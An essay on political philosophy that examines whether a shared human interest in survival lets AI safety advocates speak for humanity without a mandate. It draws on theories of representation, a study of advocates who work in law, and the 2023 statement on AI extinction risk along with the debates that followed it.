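# Whether a Shared Interest in Survival Entitles AI Safety Advocates to Speak Without a Mandate

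## The argument from shared survival and what a mandate adds

For about two decades a community of researchers and campaigners has argued that new technologies could end human life, and most scholars in the field now rank artificial intelligence (AI) as the greatest danger. They call such dangers existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and, on wider definitions, any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The community began as an academic circle in Oxford. According to Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, a study of the community's lawyers, by 2024 it had grown into dozens of non-profit organisations backed by several billion dollars, and some of its members were advising national governments.

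AI safety advocates hold no mandate, which is permission to act or speak for a group, given by that group through a procedure such as an election or a vote. Advocates usually reply that they don't need one, because everyone has a stake in survival and so anyone may warn about a danger to it. Critics answer that wanting to survive settles very little. People must still decide how likely the danger is, how it ranks against other problems and what to give up to reduce it, and critics say these are all political choices that need wider consent. The two sides are often arguing about different acts, because advocates are defending their right to warn people and critics are objecting to advocates making these choices for others.

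### The premises

Laid out in steps, the shared-survival argument runs as follows:

1. Human extinction would harm nearly everyone.
2. Nearly everyone therefore has an interest in hearing about a serious risk of it.
3. Acting on an interest that people already have needs no further permission from them.

So anyone may warn of extinction, or campaign against it, without a mandate.

Premise 1 is the safest of the three, at least for people now alive, since extinction would mean their deaths. But it concerns extinction itself, and advocates mostly talk about the risk of extinction. A catastrophe that would harm everyone gives people little reason to act if its probability is one in a billion, and experts disagree widely about the probability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over the next century, with one in ten from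 AI. William MacAskill, another philosopher in the same movement, suggested the total is probably below one percent. Bliss reports both figures and adds that such estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

The wider definition of existential risk causes a separate problem. Many advocates care about the loss of a very long future as well as the deaths of living people. Someone who badly wants to see her grandchildren grow up also cares about those deaths, and may never have thought about the very long future. Nearly everyone shares an interest in not dying, but that interest is narrower than the cause some advocates work for.

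Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because warnings take up scarce attention and false alarms can do harm. One of the advocates Bliss interviewed said that lawmakers often respond by asking how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Other advocates had found diplomats from poorer countries reluctant to back proposals on existential risk, partly because these drew attention away from problems their people already had. People's interest is therefore in hearing warnings that are roughly accurate and make their uncertainty clear.

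Bliss reports that AI safety advocates insist on stating uncertainty within their own community and scold colleagues who sound too sure. Some told him they often play the uncertainty down with policymakers, because officials dislike hearing it. Every profession adapts its message for outsiders, and this need not be dishonest. But a legislator who supports a measure after hearing the more confident version has agreed to something slightly different from what the speaker believes.

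The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where "interest" can mean either what would be good for a person or what she wants and would choose. A patient with a tumour has about as strong an interest in living as anyone can have, but a surgeon still needs her consent to operate, because the operation has drawbacks and alternatives that she is entitled to weigh. A doctor who only tells her about the tumour takes no decision away from her. Premise 3 is plausible for acts like telling her, which leave people free to decide, but false for acts like operating. The argument can seem to prove more than it does because "acting on an interest" covers both kinds of act.

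### Four acts, from a shout to an order

A passer-by who sees smoke coming out of an office block needs no authority over the people inside to run into the lobby and shout "fire". If she is wrong, they lose a few minutes and may be angry with her. She is giving a warning, and asks only for their attention. The one-sentence statement that AI scientists and executives signed in 2023, which called for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority, is mostly a warning of this kind.

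When the fire brigade arrives, she tells the officer, "Everyone in there wants you to break down the doors." She is now speaking for others, and the officer may give her words the weight of three hundred people's, though she has spoken to none of them. She is very likely right that they all want to get out, but they may not all want the doors broken, since some of them may know that the back stairs are clear. An AI safety campaigner who tells a parliament what humanity demands is also speaking for others in this way.

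Next she starts directing the evacuation. She says the lower floors should go first, by the east staircase, and somebody should turn on the sprinklers even though the water will ruin the archive on the second floor. She is now proposing a policy, which asks people to accept particular losses that fall on particular people. In the AI debate, such proposals include a pause in training or developing the most capable systems, and compute controls, which are legal limits on the chips and computing power that developers use.

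Anyone in a free country may propose an AI safety plan in her own name, because she is free to speak and petition whether or not anyone shares her interest in survival. The shared interest matters only when she claims that people have in effect agreed to the plan because they want to live. That claim is wrong, since two people can be equally keen to survive a fire and still disagree about installing sprinklers.

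Finally, she locks the west door so that nobody can use it, which compels others to comply. We normally leave that to someone like a fire officer, who has the legal power to do it and has to answer afterwards for how they used it.

An exception applies if a man has collapsed in the corridor. The passer-by may drag him out without asking because he cannot answer, anyone can see the smoke, waiting would kill him, and her power over him ends once he is outside. Criminal law has a similar exception, the necessity defence, which can excuse an offence committed to prevent a greater harm. AI fits the exception poorly because people can answer if asked, experts dispute whether there are signs of danger, and a pause or a treaty might bind everybody for years. An advocate who believes that catastrophe is months away will think the fit is closer, but that timing is also disputed.

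### What a mandate adds

Political theorists usually divide a mandate into authorisation, by which people give someone the right to represent them, and accountability, which is their power to question, sanction or remove that representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* entry draws this distinction from Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* remains central to the subject. On Pitkin's analysis, neither is a test of how good a representative is. We can use authorisation to judge only whether representatives hold their positions legitimately, and accountability to judge only whether constituents can punish them or whether they respond to constituents.

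So a mandate doesn't guarantee being right, since a minister who has one can ignore a real danger that a chemist without one has spotted. But a mandate gives people who want the same thing a way to decide when they disagree about how to get it or how much to give up for it. It also lets them change their minds later and put someone else in charge. These functions matter a great deal for a rule that will last ten years, but little for a warning like a shout of "fire".

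An advocacy group can be accountable to some degree without elections. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates accountability as sanction from accountability as giving an account, in which representatives explain what they did and why. An AI safety group can already do the second by publishing its reasoning, funding and mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven mechanisms that constrain international actors who never face voters. Several of them apply to a non-profit, since courts can punish it, funders can cut it off, peers can criticise its work, and it can lose its reputation. The funders' power is probably the strongest of these day to day, but it makes the group accountable to its donors rather than to the public.

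Elected governments also lack a mandate from many of the people their decisions affect. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, points out that voters have to judge a whole platform at once, and that military, economic and environmental problems cross the borders within which people vote. The risks of AI cross those borders too. A system trained in California might kill people in Kenya, who have no vote over the officials who regulate it. An American president has a mandate only from Americans, so the critics' demand for consent counts against governments that allow the risk as well as against activists.

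### Speaking for people who did not choose the speaker

The nearest ancestor of the shared-survival argument is the idea of virtual representation, in which someone who shares people's interests and sympathizes with their feelings and desires speaks for them, although they did not choose him. Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician and writer, described it in a 1792 public letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe about whether Catholics in Ireland should have the vote. Burke thought virtual representation could sometimes work better than elected representation. He also thought it would not last without some basis in actual elections, and he was arguing for letting some Catholics vote.

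In Pitkin's reading, Burke thought of interests as few, broad and objective, like the trading interest of a port, so a member of Parliament from one port could speak for the merchants of another. Survival fits this description well, so on Burke's terms an AI safety group could say on everyone's behalf that people do not want to die. The group could not speak for everyone in the same way about a treaty limiting computing power, because people who all want to survive still disagree about the treaty and have no single interest in it for the group to share.

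The encyclopedia entry describes a related disagreement about what Pitkin called substantive representation, which means acting in the interest of the represented. Some theorists judge it by the preferences people express, and others by an objective standard of what is good for them. An advocate who relies on everyone's interest in survival is using the objective standard. This is reasonable while she claims only that death is bad, but much less reasonable once she derives policies from that claim.

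People who share an interest in survival can still disagree about which policies threaten it. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as an emissary of the entire Jewish people and said that the coming nuclear deal with Iran threatened all of them. An essayist objected that 52 percent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. *Speaking for Others* (Salkin 2024), a philosophical study of unelected spokespeople, uses the case as an example of misrepresentation. Those 52 percent presumably wanted the Jewish people to survive but disagreed with Netanyahu about whether the deal threatened that survival.

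If a common interest isn't enough to show that a speaker represents the people she names, something else has to. In *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, Saward (2016) argues that acceptance does this. He defines a representative claim as a claim to represent the interests of a person, group or thing, or to know what represents them. Anyone can make such a claim. It is democratically legitimate to the extent that the appropriate constituency keeps accepting it, in conditions where people can refuse without threats or undue burdens and rival claims get a hearing. Saward allows no independent standard of good representation, so being right about AI would not make an advocate's claim any more legitimate.

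Saward argues that unelected speakers can take up one neglected issue instead of a whole platform, react to sudden events and ignore national borders. Since they have no office to point to, they must also make their claims openly. All of this suits an AI safety group. On his test, such a group may claim to speak for humanity, but humanity has not yet accepted the claim. A long list of signatures is evidence that the signatories accept it. Showing that everyone else accepts it would require evidence from them, and if few people accepted the claim when free to accept or reject it, that would count against the group. Where people lack that freedom, Saward allows a second-best judgement: a democrat may favour speakers who are working to make it possible. By this measure, a safety group that campaigned for public hearings on AI would do better than one that lobbied privately for the perfect rule.

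Montanaro asks more directly who is behind the speaker. She studies self-appointed representatives, people or groups that claim to speak for others without being elected or appointed. She distinguishes their claimed constituency, the people they say they speak for, from their authorising constituency, the people who can approve their work and hold them to account. The singer Bono claimed to speak for Africans on debt and AIDS, but the people who could authorise him were the members of his organisation, ONE, which then had more than seven million. If few of those members are African, Montanaro thinks we should worry about paternalism, though Bono may still do Africans some good.

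An AI safety group's two constituencies differ about as much as they can, since one is all of humanity and the other is some donors, staff and members. Montanaro would not reject the group for that reason, because she also looks at effects and accepts that people may benefit from a representative whom they do not or cannot authorise. But her case for self-appointed representatives is strongest where they bring in people whom elections leave out, and she warns that those who speak for the already well served may make politics less equal. Humanity includes both kinds of people, so by her criteria a group that draws attention to people with no vote over AI policy has a better claim than one that speaks for humanity and mostly passes on the worries of its own social circle.

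In Salkin's account, a person becomes an informal political representative when an audience treats them as speaking for others. This can happen without the person wanting it or even knowing. Her example is a neighbour who complains to the city council in a personal capacity, but whom the councillors take to be speaking for the whole street. Informal representatives gain power to influence how the audience sees the people they represent, and this power gives them duties, which include taking due care, consulting, being transparent, welcoming criticism and tolerating dissent.

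A disclaimer may not free AI safety advocates from these duties. If a researcher tells a parliamentary committee that she speaks only for herself, but the committee still treats her as speaking for a frightened public, she acquires some of them. She may continue to warn the committee, but she should tell it that many people disagree with her.

Salkin also separates influence from authority, which the shared-survival argument tends to blur. A speaker gains influence when an audience treats them as a group's representative, but they need the group's authorisation to negotiate or make concessions for it. In 1895 Booker T. Washington, speaking in Atlanta before Black and white southerners, called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and pledged the patient help of Black Americans. W. E. B. Du Bois, among others, criticised him for making concessions he had no right to make. An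 AI safety group can argue for accepting slower medical research in exchange for a pause, but it would make the same mistake if it told a government that the public will accept that exchange, because it has no authority to agree on the public's behalf.

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein would drop most of this discussion. In an article on international non-governmental organisations, she argues that it is beside the point that no one elected Oxfam, because such organisations mostly do not act as representatives, and that we should ask whether they misuse their power. Her argument fits many AI safety groups, which write reports, fund research and suggest wording for bills without ever claiming to speak for anyone. On Rubenstein's approach they could go on doing so without a mandate, and critics would ask who pays for the work, which officials it reaches, whom it crowds out and who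 is harmed if it is wrong. A group that says it represents nobody has answered Montanaro, but it would still have to answer these questions.

These writers would all let anyone warn others of a danger, and none treats a shared interest as permission to compel people. They disagree about what a group must show before others should accept that it speaks for them.

### If everyone is at risk, everyone has a say

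Much of this literature rests on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In her doctoral thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Montanaro describes the principle as central to most contemporary theories of democracy and bases the case for self-appointed representatives on it. People who are affected by a decision but belong to no electoral district may need someone to bring them together and speak for them.

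This principle helps advocates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". A company that builds a technology while believing this is making a decision that affects everyone, and hardly any of those people have a say in it. The principle also gives advocates a reason to warn people that does not depend on premise 3, because people cannot use their say over a decision they have never heard of. On this view, an advocate who raises the alarm serves democracy even if she turns out to be wrong about the risk.

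The principle also implies that if everyone is at risk from AI, everyone has a claim to help decide the response. The response affects people too. A long pause might delay a drug that a patient needs, or make a poor country wait longer for cheap tutoring, and these people are as affected as anyone. If an advocate argues that AI is everybody's business because the threat is so large, it follows that the matter is not hers alone to settle, and the larger she says the threat is, the stronger this conclusion becomes.

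The principle requires only "some say", which is much less than a veto. A rule that nobody may act until eight billion people have agreed would leave the decision to whoever is already building the technology. The principle does not specify how much say is enough or what procedure should provide it. It also offers no practical way to give a say to people who do not exist yet, the people many advocates have most in mind.

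### How advocates make the case themselves

Bliss's study is the closest look so far at how people inside the movement think about these questions. He spent three years on it and interviewed 53 people. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he also observed the Legal Priorities Project, a small non-profit that students and a visiting professor founded at Harvard Law School in 2020, and sat in on 59 of its online meetings. He acknowledges that he came to take part in the group's strategic discussions, that he broadly agrees existential risk matters, and that his good relations with his subjects probably colour some of his interpretations. He studied lawyers and policy people rather than the protesters outside company offices, and most of his quotations are anonymous. The study is a sympathetic account of how one careful part of the movement reasons, and it can't show how common each view is elsewhere.

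One participant came close to stating the pure shared-survival argument, calling this in some ways "the most inclusive movement, because it's trying to preserve everything". The movement is inclusive in whom it hopes to benefit, but that does not mean those people chose its advocates or are well represented among them. Participants told Bliss that their community still has too many white men and too many people from rich countries. A 2020 survey of effective altruists, the philanthropic movement from which these advocates mostly come, found that about 70 percent of respondents were male and 76 percent were white only.

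Many participants thought of future generations as something like their clients, and they had two answers to the question of how anyone could know what such clients want. One was that people in the future will want their basic needs met, meaning survival and a minimum of well-being, whatever else they value. The other was to keep options open by avoiding anything irreversible, so that later people can choose for themselves. Both answers are modest, and their strength is that they support preventing extinction without requiring any guess about future politics. But they give very little guidance on means. A world government that monitored every computer might meet basic needs while closing off many options, and an advocate who cared about both would have to choose.

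Some participants doubted that they "represent" future people. They said that representing someone implies a duty like a trustee's or a lawyer's, and they could not see how to have such a duty towards people who can never send instructions. One preferred the term "internal accountability", which would come from the integrity of the advocates' own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing the most good. This stretches the word if accountability is a power that other people hold over a representative, because even a strict conscience gives other people no such power. Other participants worried that answering only to a distant and silent population might mean answering to nobody, and might leave their own biases unchecked.

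The sharpest challenge to the idea of a mandate came from a participant who thought that following the prevailing values of people alive today might be "almost irresponsible". They argued that people are bad at taking in low-probability risks and at caring about those who will live far in the future, so an advocate who simply did what people today wanted would be failing future generations. Another participant added that democratic theory is exclusive because it counts only people now alive.

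Both points have some merit, since future people have no vote and humans do misjudge rare disasters. But the first participant has given up the premise that made the shared-survival argument attractive, that the advocate is only acting on what people already want and so needs no permission. If what people want is the obstacle, she is acting on her own judgement about what they ought to want, and she needs a different defence. Bias is also a good reason to explain the risk better and ask people again, rather than leave them out. Advocates have biases too, which outsiders are usually quicker to spot.

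Bliss gives one small example of explaining and asking again. A member of the Legal Priorities Project from Kenya ran an eleven-week fellowship for around sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of them at first found the focus on the far future "almost ridiculous", given poverty, hunger and corruption at home. He reported that by the end they had changed their minds drastically and rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern. The example shows that people well beyond Oxford can come to share this concern. But it is a teacher's report on his own course, and eleven weeks with a committed advocate is not the open contest among rival claims that Saward has in mind.

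Most of the people Bliss met did not share the "almost irresponsible" view. They thought they owed something to the living as well, since a catastrophe would kill living people and would probably hit the poor hardest. Some reminded themselves that the $5,000 an event about future generations costs could have saved a child from a preventable disease. But they had no procedure for holding themselves to account. Bliss found that they tended to worry about "going broad", the kind of mass organising that has helped hold other movements' lawyers to account, because it might disrupt their careful prioritising and turn existential risk into a partisan issue. He notes one proposal from the wider movement for citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. The living would choose the members or draw them by lot, and the unborn would still have no way to complain.

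## The 2023 statement on extinction risk, a warning without a remedy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* with a list of signatories. The statement is a single 22-word sentence, according to which reducing the danger that AI will cause human extinction should be "a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It is probably the closest AI safety advocates have come to issuing a bare warning, like a shout of "fire".

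More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former UN disarmament chief and several professors at Chinese universities. Yann LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed when the list came out.

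The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. The list is good evidence of what the signatories believed, or were willing to endorse publicly, but it isn't a poll, since it leaves out people who declined to sign.

### What the organisers left out

The sentence contains no probability, no date and no account of how AI might kill people. It also proposes no remedy, whereas an open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the organisers had not wanted to push a menu of 30 interventions, because that "dilutes the message". They kept the text short to unite experts who shared a general worry but might disagree about the specific risks or what to do.

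The organisers were sensible to leave out a remedy, and in doing so they conceded much of what critics of the shared-survival argument say. They expected that people who agreed about the danger would disagree about what to do, and they were right. The Center later helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made their developers liable for some harms. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it, although both men and OpenAI's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

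The signatories mainly warned, which is the first of the four acts that run from warning to compelling. Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. This reason matches premise 2 of the shared-survival argument almost exactly. The organisers also wanted to create common knowledge, a state in which people know something and know that others know it too. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. A signatory needs no mandate to report her own fear, because she is speaking for herself.

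The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement. It said the statement "affirms growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The organisers were beginning to speak for others, and on thin evidence, because a person can believe that AI threatens humanity without ranking it with nuclear war. Hendrycks also called for the same level of effort that countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, which is a proposal about resources, though still a vague one.

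In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, their review of research on existential risk from AI. As far as her words show, she treated the signatories as experts on a danger, not as anybody's representatives. Experts can gain a great deal of influence this way without claiming to speak for the public.

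### A global priority is a ranking

Leaving out remedies removed most of the contested choices from the sentence, but "priority" can still be read in two ways. On a weak reading, the signatories meant only that governments should take the risk seriously. Hardly anyone could object to that unless they thought the risk was negligible. On a strong reading, they meant that governments should move money, staff and attention to this risk from other work. The wording slightly favours the weak reading, since it says "a" priority rather than "the" priority and places extinction "alongside" other dangers rather than above them. But pandemics and nuclear war are among the largest dangers that governments plan for, so a minister who took the comparison seriously would have to change her budget.

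AI experts do not agree on how to rank the dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk most worried them for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, in their top three, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. These results are compatible with the views of the 2023 signatories, because someone can expect disinformation to do more harm by 2030 and still fear extinction later. But they make expert agreement a poor argument for putting any single AI risk first.

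Critics objected to the ranking almost immediately. They first argued that people can only worry about so much, and that talk of extinction draws concern away from those whom AI is already hurting. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in The Nation that year accused the signatories of drowning out reports that companies were using AI to take artists' work, control their staff and replace employees with algorithms and badly paid workers in poorer countries.

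Funding drew the same complaint. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) pointed to $336 million that one American funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. Their position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, was written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that many researchers on present harms believe the people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and place more sympathisers in influential jobs. The people worried about extinction dispute that they have more resources.

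Critics also thought the warning suited the companies whose leaders had signed it. The Nation's essayist called it marketing, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Altman had recently supported government licences for makers of the largest models, which the essayist expected to protect firms already rich enough to comply. He had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned rules. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if it keeps control of its AI and no longer matter if it loses control and everyone dies. A rule against biased hiring software, however, might cost the company money next year.

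These complaints raise the question of who gets to rank the dangers. Bristow and colleagues quote one critic who thinks AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. If so, we should expect wealthy technologists to find extinction the most vivid danger, since their money can't protect them from it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about rich countries. It objects to calling existential risk the most important danger while disinformation is already doing damage in places such as Kenya, though it doesn't dismiss existential risk. A Kenyan voter who has just lived through an election full of false stories can want to survive as much as Altman does and still rank the two dangers differently.

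### Whether other harms lost attention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the critics in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They point out that the objection requires several things to be true at once. Executives must in fact dominate the debate, for example, or politicians must be writing laws about distant dangers. Talk of extinction must have caused this, and people must be doing less about present harms as a result.

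They find most of these links weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. Companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down their dangers, and a firm that tells voters its product might kill them invites regulation. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and the California governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed several bills on deepfakes.

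Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he is not neutral in this dispute. The paper still concedes that some distraction is possible. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose between the two. In the Californian example, the governor was not distracted, but legislators had spent months on a bill about catastrophes, and nobody knows what else they would have done with the time.

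The best evidence on ordinary people's concern about AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, the researchers showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

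This counts heavily against the simplest version of the objection, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. It tells us much less about institutions. A reader can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. On institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organisations in that field. These findings rule out a collapse, but interest in present harms might still have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

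The critics' evidence has a matching weakness. Loi and colleagues report large grants for work on AI safety but do not show that the donors would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or surveillance. Donors who fear extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead. Judging by the measurements so far, talk of extinction probably does not make the public care less about present harms, but its effect on budgets and legislative time is unknown. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) reaches much the same conclusion, calling the dispute "contested" and listing funding and regulatory attention among the open questions.

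People also still question the motives behind the statement. In a discussion titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, members of an online forum for effective altruists debated whether the companies wanted to shape regulation in their own favour. One commenter replied that most signatories were academics, who had no such stake. Another answered that professors also benefit when attention shifts from problems they contribute to and could fix towards one where they can do little beyond signing a statement. This is a fair worry about some signatories, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

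By 2025 some critics had moved to a better argument. Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from very capable systems, but they object to an "illusion of neutrality". Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so a campaign against it seems apolitical, and its organizers can avoid arguing about trade-offs that would divide their supporters. This directly challenges the shared-survival argument, and the critics are right on this point, because people who agree that extinction is terrible may still disagree about how to rank the risks.

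Loi and colleagues then criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a campaigner multiplies even a one percent chance of extinction by almost endless future generations, no present injustice can outweigh the result. Some advocates reason like this, but signing the 2023 statement doesn't require it. A signatory could care only about people now alive and still think that extinction belongs on a list with pandemics.

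Bareis and colleagues (2026) also want attention to move to the present, especially to who owns AI systems and how societies come to depend on them. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so their findings cover older work about weaker systems. They also left out the reports and essays in which much of this debate takes place.

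The dispute between the two sides may also be misplaced. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, if false stories spread by AI leave a country unable to agree on basic facts, it will handle the next pandemic badly. Bristow and colleagues find that both sides want stronger regulation and often back the same proposals. A legislator has to rank the dangers only when a proposal helps with just one of them.

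### How many people think extinction would be bad

Most critics of the ranking accept that extinction would be terrible, and advocates often assume that everyone agrees. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this assumption in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of experiments with 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. In a first study of 183 Americans, about 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad.

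They then asked a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They judged whether the gap was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Many philosophers who work on existential risk choose the gap between the second and third, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years, while extinction is final. Only about 23 percent of participants agreed.

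The researchers varied the question to find out why. About 44 percent of people said extinction was uniquely bad when the victims were zebras instead of humans, and about 47 percent did when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. The share also rose when the researchers reminded people to think about long-term consequences, and it became a clear majority when the researchers told them humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. The researchers concluded that most people judge a catastrophe mainly by the death and suffering it causes at the time.

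These results fit the 2023 sentence rather well. Someone who thinks that killing 80 percent of humanity is nearly as bad as killing all of it has good reason to put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war rather than far above them. But the participants lived in two rich countries, and their answers changed a lot with the wording.

A small minority, including some people who know how to build the machines, would accept or even welcome the replacement of humans by machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook with him, signed the Center's statement. A larger group, the transhumanists, see value in people becoming something more than human, though many of them hope to live to experience it. Nobody knows how many members of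 the public agree with either view. A warning doesn't need the agreement of people like Sutton, who can ignore it, but their views are a problem for anyone who claims that all of humanity wants the same thing.

### Extinction and the loss of potential

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes the broader objection that the academic field from which much of AI safety grew speaks for humanity while defining its subject by values that few humans hold. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded much of the field, defined existential risk to include the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". For him, that means failing to reach and keep technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible.

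Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe has odd consequences. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived on Earth for another billion years in peace and equality, but with no major new technology, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. They trace the definition to transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize total well-being), and a strong form of longtermism, a combination they call the techno-utopian approach.

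Each of these beliefs is uncommon, and people who hold all three are presumably rarer still. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. There is less evidence about the general public, as Cremer and Kemp admit, so "unrepresentative" is a reasonable inference rather than a measured fact. The 2019 experiments support the inference, because most participants did not treat the loss of a long future as the worst part of extinction until the researchers prompted them.

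The 2023 statement avoids most of this criticism because it mentions extinction but not humanity's potential. Someone who would be happy for humanity to live quietly for a billion years could sign it. Cremer and Kemp treat extinction as an outcome that most people would probably agree to avoid, and they recommend that scholars study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable.

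It doesn't escape completely, because the ranking may still depend on counting future generations. If AI has a one percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is about 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and an advocate can call that a global priority without mentioning future generations. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is about 8,000. An advocate who still wants to rank that with nuclear war will probably have to count people who do not exist yet, which relies on values that many of her listeners don't share. The statement's wording fits both arguments, so a reader can't tell which one a signatory had in mind.

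Cremer and Kemp also worry about what frightened governments do. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and kept much of the surveillance that followed. Their main example is nuclear war, to which the Center compared AI. Fear of a sudden Soviet attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch, and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control of the military. The signatories didn't ask for such measures, but a government that treats AI like nuclear war could copy them, and the statement proposes no alternative.

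Their own answer is to put proposals for reducing risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for wider approval before acting. An assembly given the 2023 sentence would have only the ranking to decide. Its members would have to ask how much money and attention to move and from where, and they would want to know how likely extinction is before answering.

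## Forecasting studies and disagreement about the probability of extinction

Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In 2022 and again in 2023, researchers had people who disagreed argue with each other for months, and the two sides barely changed their estimates. These results count against one argument for letting advocates speak without a mandate. The argument is that because everyone wants to live, people have good reason to correct one another's mistakes, and should settle on roughly the same number once they have seen the same evidence. An advocate who knew the evidence well could then fairly claim to say what everyone else would think after studying it.

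### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good estimates that both groups could accept.

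Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts by working in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about extinction in 2100, since participants would have had to wait 78 years and nobody would be alive to be paid if extinction happened. They used reciprocal scoring instead, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

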